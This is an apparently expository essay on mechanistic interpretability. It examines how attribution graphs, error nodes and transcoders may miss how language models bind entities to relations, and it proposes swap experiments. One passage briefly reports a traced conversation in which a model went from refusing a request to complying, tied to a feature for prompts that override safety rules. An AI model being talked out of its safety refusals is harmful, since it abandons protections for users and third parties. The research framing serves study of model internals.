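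Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for password-stealing software with most of the words scrambled, and the model refused. They couldn't trace what had activated the refusal features because almost all the graph's nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. This didn't surprise them, since the transcoder had rarely trained on similar text. But it means errors are largest on unusual text, and the most demanding tests of binding use unusual combinations.

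The best-known figure is the estimate by Lindsey and colleagues that they gained satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts. This is their own judgement about prompts they chose rather than a score, and they say it is hard to quantify precisely. They add that even their successful case studies capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The estimate can't be carried over to prompts that require binding, where the success rate could easily be lower because the model relies more on attention.

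### When a small error decides the answer

High scores can also mislead on questions about binding, because they measure influence on an output rather than on the choice between outputs, where binding shows up. Suppose a model has to choose between Rome and Paris as Bob's city. If city features add 4.0 to the output scores of both, while an error node raises one and lowers the other, only the error node affects the choice.

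| Source | "Rome" | "Paris" | "Rome" minus "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|
| City features | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Error node | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 |

The features provide 4.0 / 4.5 = 89% of the influence on each output, so the replacement score is 0.89 if no other errors are involved. But the features don't favour either city, and the model answers "Rome" entirely because of the error.

Researchers can avoid this problem by tracing the difference between two outputs, an option that Hanna and colleagues built into circuit-tracer. In the example, the city features would then have no edge to the output, and the replacement score would be 0. For binding prompts, the difference between the right filler and its competitor is therefore a better target than the right answer alone, because scores for the right answer mostly reflect how well the features explain why the model names a city at all.

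### What the errors might contain

Ameisen and colleagues attribute the errors partly to dictionaries too small to have a feature for every concept the model represents. This possible cause is the least damaging to feature-based explanation, because larger dictionaries should gradually fix it. Reconstruction improved as their transcoders grew, although the gains in graph scores diminished.

Another possibility is that some of the model's activity doesn't consist of sparse features. The continuous identifiers that Feng and Steinhardt found may be an example, and a larger dictionary wouldn't necessarily capture them better.

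The errors could also contain the relations. If a model has a combined direction for "Alice loves Bob" that is too rare to get its own feature, the graph would have nodes for Alice, Bob and loving, but the information about who loves whom would be in an error node. This would be the worst case for the reply that relations lie in the connections between features.

Most experiments on reconstruction error have used sparse autoencoders rather than transcoders. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Joshua Engels, Logan Riggs and Max Tegmark showed that a linear function of the model's original activity could predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its length. Larger and smaller autoencoders also mostly reconstructed the same passages poorly.

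A missing feature would leave an error that can be predicted linearly from the activations, because the feature's strength is roughly a linear function of them. Engels et al. found fewer signs of unlearned features in the part of the error that they couldn't predict this way. So missing concepts may account for a good share of the error, but it seems to contain something else too. Engels et al. didn't test whether any of the error concerns relations.

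Removing the errors shows whether a model's performance depends on them. Samuel Marks and colleagues did this in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, which traces circuits through autoencoder features. Performance fell sharply when they removed errors in the residual stream, and less when they removed errors in MLP and attention outputs. This is mildly encouraging for attribution graphs, whose error nodes represent missing MLP output.

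One of their tasks comes close to testing binding. After "The girl that the assistants hate", the model has to continue with a singular verb, although "assistants" is plural and closer to the verb. An unordered list of the words wouldn't be enough to choose the verb, because the model has to know which noun is the subject. In the circuit for Gemma 2 2B, the strongest error node, at layer 17, feeds a "plural subject" feature at layer 18. The circuit has a feature for the result, but part of what produced it is unexplained.

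In a 2025 follow-up on the same task, removing the residual errors destroyed the model's performance, and restoring a narrow group of features in the late-middle layers repaired it completely. The work was preliminary, but one explanation is that relational information passes through the errors for a few layers and then reappears in a form that ordinary features capture. The same project also looked for logical combinations of simpler features in the errors, but the results were inconclusive.

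Binding could also go unnoticed in activity that the autoencoders reproduce well. In the ICML 2026 study of facts such as "Alice lives in Paris", the address joining person and relation was in such activity, but no feature represented it cleanly. Reducing the errors would not have made the address easier to read.

When a dictionary lacks a relevant feature, attribution can also overstate the influence of the features it has. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) traces a 14-turn conversation in which a model went from refusing a request to complying and then to repeating itself. A dictionary trained on the average activity of each turn had a feature for prompts that try to override safety rules, and tracing back from the repetitive output led to that feature. An ordinary dictionary had no such feature, and tracing with it led to "chemical compound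 names" and "JSON". The more sensible result isn't necessarily more accurate, but the case shows how much attribution can depend on which features a dictionary has.

### Exchanging only the errors

A direct test would move the errors from one prompt to another and leave the features unchanged. Take the prompts "Alice is in Paris. Bob is in Rome. Bob is in" and "Alice is in Rome. Bob is in Paris. Bob is in". An experimenter would record the features and errors on both, then rerun the first prompt with its own features and the second prompt's errors. If the answer changed from "Rome" to "Paris", the errors would contain information that distinguishes the two arrangements.

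The exchange would have to stop at some layer, and the original model would run normally from there. Attention would also have to respond to the change. If the experimenter froze attention, as in most tests of attribution graphs, an identifier that works by directing attention would have no effect.

This simple version has a weakness, because the errors on the word "Rome", for example, could include some aspect of Rome that the features miss. Moving the errors would then change the answer without revealing anything about binding. Even at the final word, where the two prompts match, the errors in later layers could include the answer the model has already retrieved.

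A better design would use different cities in the second prompt, such as "Bob is in Oslo. Alice is in Cairo. Bob is in". The experimenter would take the errors from only the last three words, which are the same in both prompts, and insert them into the original prompt about Paris and Rome. Prakash and colleagues applied the same logic to the model's whole activity to separate a reference to a drink from the drink itself.

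| Answer after the exchange | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| "Rome" | The model doesn't need these errors to choose, or the features contain the same information |
| "Paris" | The errors carry a reference such as "first pair" |
| "Oslo" | The errors carry the city itself |

Only an answer of "Paris" would suggest that the errors contain binding information. Neither the inserted errors nor the final words refer to Paris, so the model would have to look it up in the first pair of the original text.

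The test also needs controls. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the local replacement model matches the original model only on the given input, because its error terms are specific to that input. Combining one prompt's features with another's errors could create activity that the model never produces on its own, and "Paris" might result from that abnormal activity. A second exchange should therefore use "Alice is in Oslo. Bob is in Cairo. Bob is in", where Bob's city comes second, as it does in the original prompt. The answer should then stay "Rome".

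The reverse experiment, keeping the errors and exchanging the features, would also help. If the answer always followed the features and never the errors, that would be good evidence that the features contain whatever binding information the MLPs provide. A researcher would still have to find that information among the features. As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published either version.

### A perfect score without binding

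The graph could leave out binding even if the errors contained nothing about it. Error nodes measure only the MLP output that the features fail to reproduce. The graph takes the attention patterns directly from the original model, so the error nodes don't measure how much of the model's attention is unexplained.

The extreme case is a model without MLP layers, such as the small transformer that learned who lives in which city. A transcoder would have nothing to replace in it, so its graph would have no error nodes. Both scores would be exactly 1, even though the graph wouldn't show how the model matched the question to the right fact.

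In larger models, the same omission can make the errors look less important than they are. Suppose an error vector on "Rome" contains the tag that links it to Bob, and the tag only affects where later heads attend. The error vector then has no path to the output in the graph, so its calculated influence is zero and it doesn't lower either score. Replacing it with noise could still make the model answer "Paris", although the graph would predict no change.

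A measure of how well a graph explains binding would therefore also need to cover attention scores. Kamath and colleagues break those scores into contributions from pairs of features, which leaves terms that involve errors in the query, the key or both. The replacement score doesn't include these terms, but one could report how much of the difference between the attention scores for "Rome" and "Paris" comes from them.

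### Features that matter by being off

Attribution graphs normally show only active features, but a model's answer can depend on keeping a feature off. Lindsey and colleagues found that when a user asks Haiku a question, "can't answer" features are on by default, and features for well-known people suppress them. Suppose a "can't answer" feature receives 3.0 from the general context and −4.0 from Michael Jordan features. Its total of −1.0 is below the threshold, so the feature is inactive and has no node. The graph therefore omits the −4.0, even though the model might have declined to answer without it.

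Ameisen and colleagues can add an inactive feature to a graph if they already suspect that it matters, but finding it among tens of millions of others is harder. To narrow the search, they compared prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin, and focused on features active on at least one prompt in each pair. They also suggest removing active features one at a time to see which inactive ones switch on.

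Suppression could easily play a part in binding. To answer a question about Bob, a model might boost "say Rome" and also suppress "say Paris" because Paris is paired with Alice. If the suppression worked, the "say Paris" feature would be inactive and so missing from the graph, along with the evidence that the model kept the two pairs apart. A reader would see the support for Rome and might conclude that Paris played no part in the answer.

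Swapping the roles in a prompt gives the kind of comparison that Ameisen and colleagues used. When Paris becomes Bob's city, the "say Paris" feature should switch on, which gives researchers a reason to add it to the first graph and look for negative arrows into it. This comparison won't find a feature that is off in both prompts, such as one that signals confusion about who lives where.

### The same output by a different mechanism

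The gaps so far are all things the graph leaves out. A graph can also be wrong about what it includes, because a transcoder can produce the right output by a different computation from the model's.

Suppose an MLP turns three numbers into their absolute values, and the input (1, −1, 1) is very common in training. A faithful transcoder would use separate features for the three numbers, so three would be active on this input. A sparser transcoder could memorise the input with a single feature that computes

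(x₁ − x₂ + x₃) / 3

and writes the result to all three outputs. Both give (1, 1, 1) with no error. But if the second number changes to −2, the MLP produces (1, 2, 1), while the memorising feature produces 4/3 three times. Anthropic's *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (2025) describes a similar failure, in which a transcoder memorises an input that recurs in its training data.

Something similar could happen with a common pair such as Romeo and Juliet. A model might use general features for "Romeo as lover" and "Juliet as loved", while the transcoder uses fewer features by learning a single one for "Romeo loves Juliet". The graph would then look like a lookup table even though the model had bound the roles correctly. So a pair-specific feature in a graph isn't conclusive evidence that the model memorised the pair.

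Ameisen and colleagues tested how well their graphs predict the original model's behaviour by switching off every feature, one at a time, in the graphs for 20 prompts. They compared the effect on later features with the influence that the graph assigned, and found a Spearman rank correlation of 0.72. A correlation of 1 would mean that the graph ranked the effects perfectly, and 0 would mean that its ranking was unrelated to the measured effects.

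The agreement is reasonably good, and it supports using graphs to decide which features to investigate. But the measure ignores whether an effect is positive or negative, and constrained patching guarantees some of the agreement. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence about the long indirect routes that make attribution graphs interesting.

They also compared the whole local replacement model with the original by making the same small change to both at one token and measuring how the effects spread through the layers, with attention frozen in both. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. A cosine of 0.8 means that they point about 37 degrees apart. Even with the best possible match in length, that difference in direction would produce an error of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so direction could account for most of the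 mismatch at this stage.

Further on, the agreement gets much worse. The direction of the change gradually gets less accurate, but its size can become badly wrong, perhaps because the replacement model keeps the normalisation denominators fixed. Larger dictionaries reconstruct the original activity better but did slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on size, so a lower reconstruction error doesn't guarantee a more faithful mechanism.

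These results can be consistent with the successful interventions in the case studies, partly because the case studies apply a less demanding test. Ameisen and colleagues usually change a whole supernode, check whether other groups go up or down, and report the layer range where the effect is largest. A graph can pass such a test while being wrong about the sizes of most individual effects.

Binding requires more precision than this. Swapping Alice and Bob changes only how the person features connect and leaves their total activity roughly the same. A test showing that the person features matter can therefore succeed even if the graph has those connections wrong.

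Longer texts also seem to make the effects of interventions harder to predict. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* tests the 40 strongest edges between layers in each graph, using 300 conversations and three kinds of autoencoder, for 36,000 interventions in total. The graphs predicted the direction of the effect correctly nearly every time, and at least 95% of the time in any single graph. The predicted and measured sizes also agreed substantially, but less so as the conversations grew from two turns to six. The study attributes this to indirect effects that a linear approximation misses. It covers only the strongest edges in autoencoder graphs, so it doesn't show how accurate weak edges in transcoder graphs would be. Still, a long list of people and cities may test a graph's accuracy harder than a short one, regardless of how well the model itself handles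 the list.

### What a partial graph can establish

Defenders of attribution graphs acknowledge these gaps but argue that a graph can identify a real mechanism without identifying all of them.

Hanna and colleagues, for example, tested the Texas step by repeating the swap experiment on Gemma 2 2B with a transcoder of 2.5 million features. Before the intervention, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 44%. They then set the Texas features to −4 times their normal activation and the California features to 10 times their value on the Oakland prompt. "Sacramento" became the top answer at 30%, and "Austin" fell to 9%. The errors in the graph don't undermine this result, because they measured it in the original model. These features could control which state's capital Gemma named, even if the model was also doing other things.

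The reply works less well for claims that something is absent. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned rhymes in only about half the poems they investigated. They say that the model may not always plan, or that the transcoder may lack features for some of the planned words. We can't tell from the graphs alone which explanation is right. They also caution that if graphs were used to check a model for dangerous behaviour, failing to find a problem would be only very modest evidence that none exists.

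An explanation of binding needs to show that Rome contributes to the answer about Bob and that Paris, Alice's city, doesn't contribute in the same way. A partial graph supported by an intervention can establish the first, positive claim. For the negative claim, a missing arrow from Paris is ambiguous. The model may have kept the pairs separate, or Paris may have influenced the answer through an error node, an attention score or a feature that was off.

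Interventions can make the negative claim more convincing. If changing Alice's city inside the model doesn't change the answer about Bob, but changing Bob's city does, the model is treating the two pairs differently, whatever the graph omits. This wouldn't show how the model does so, but it would distinguish a real difference between the pairs from a gap in the graph.
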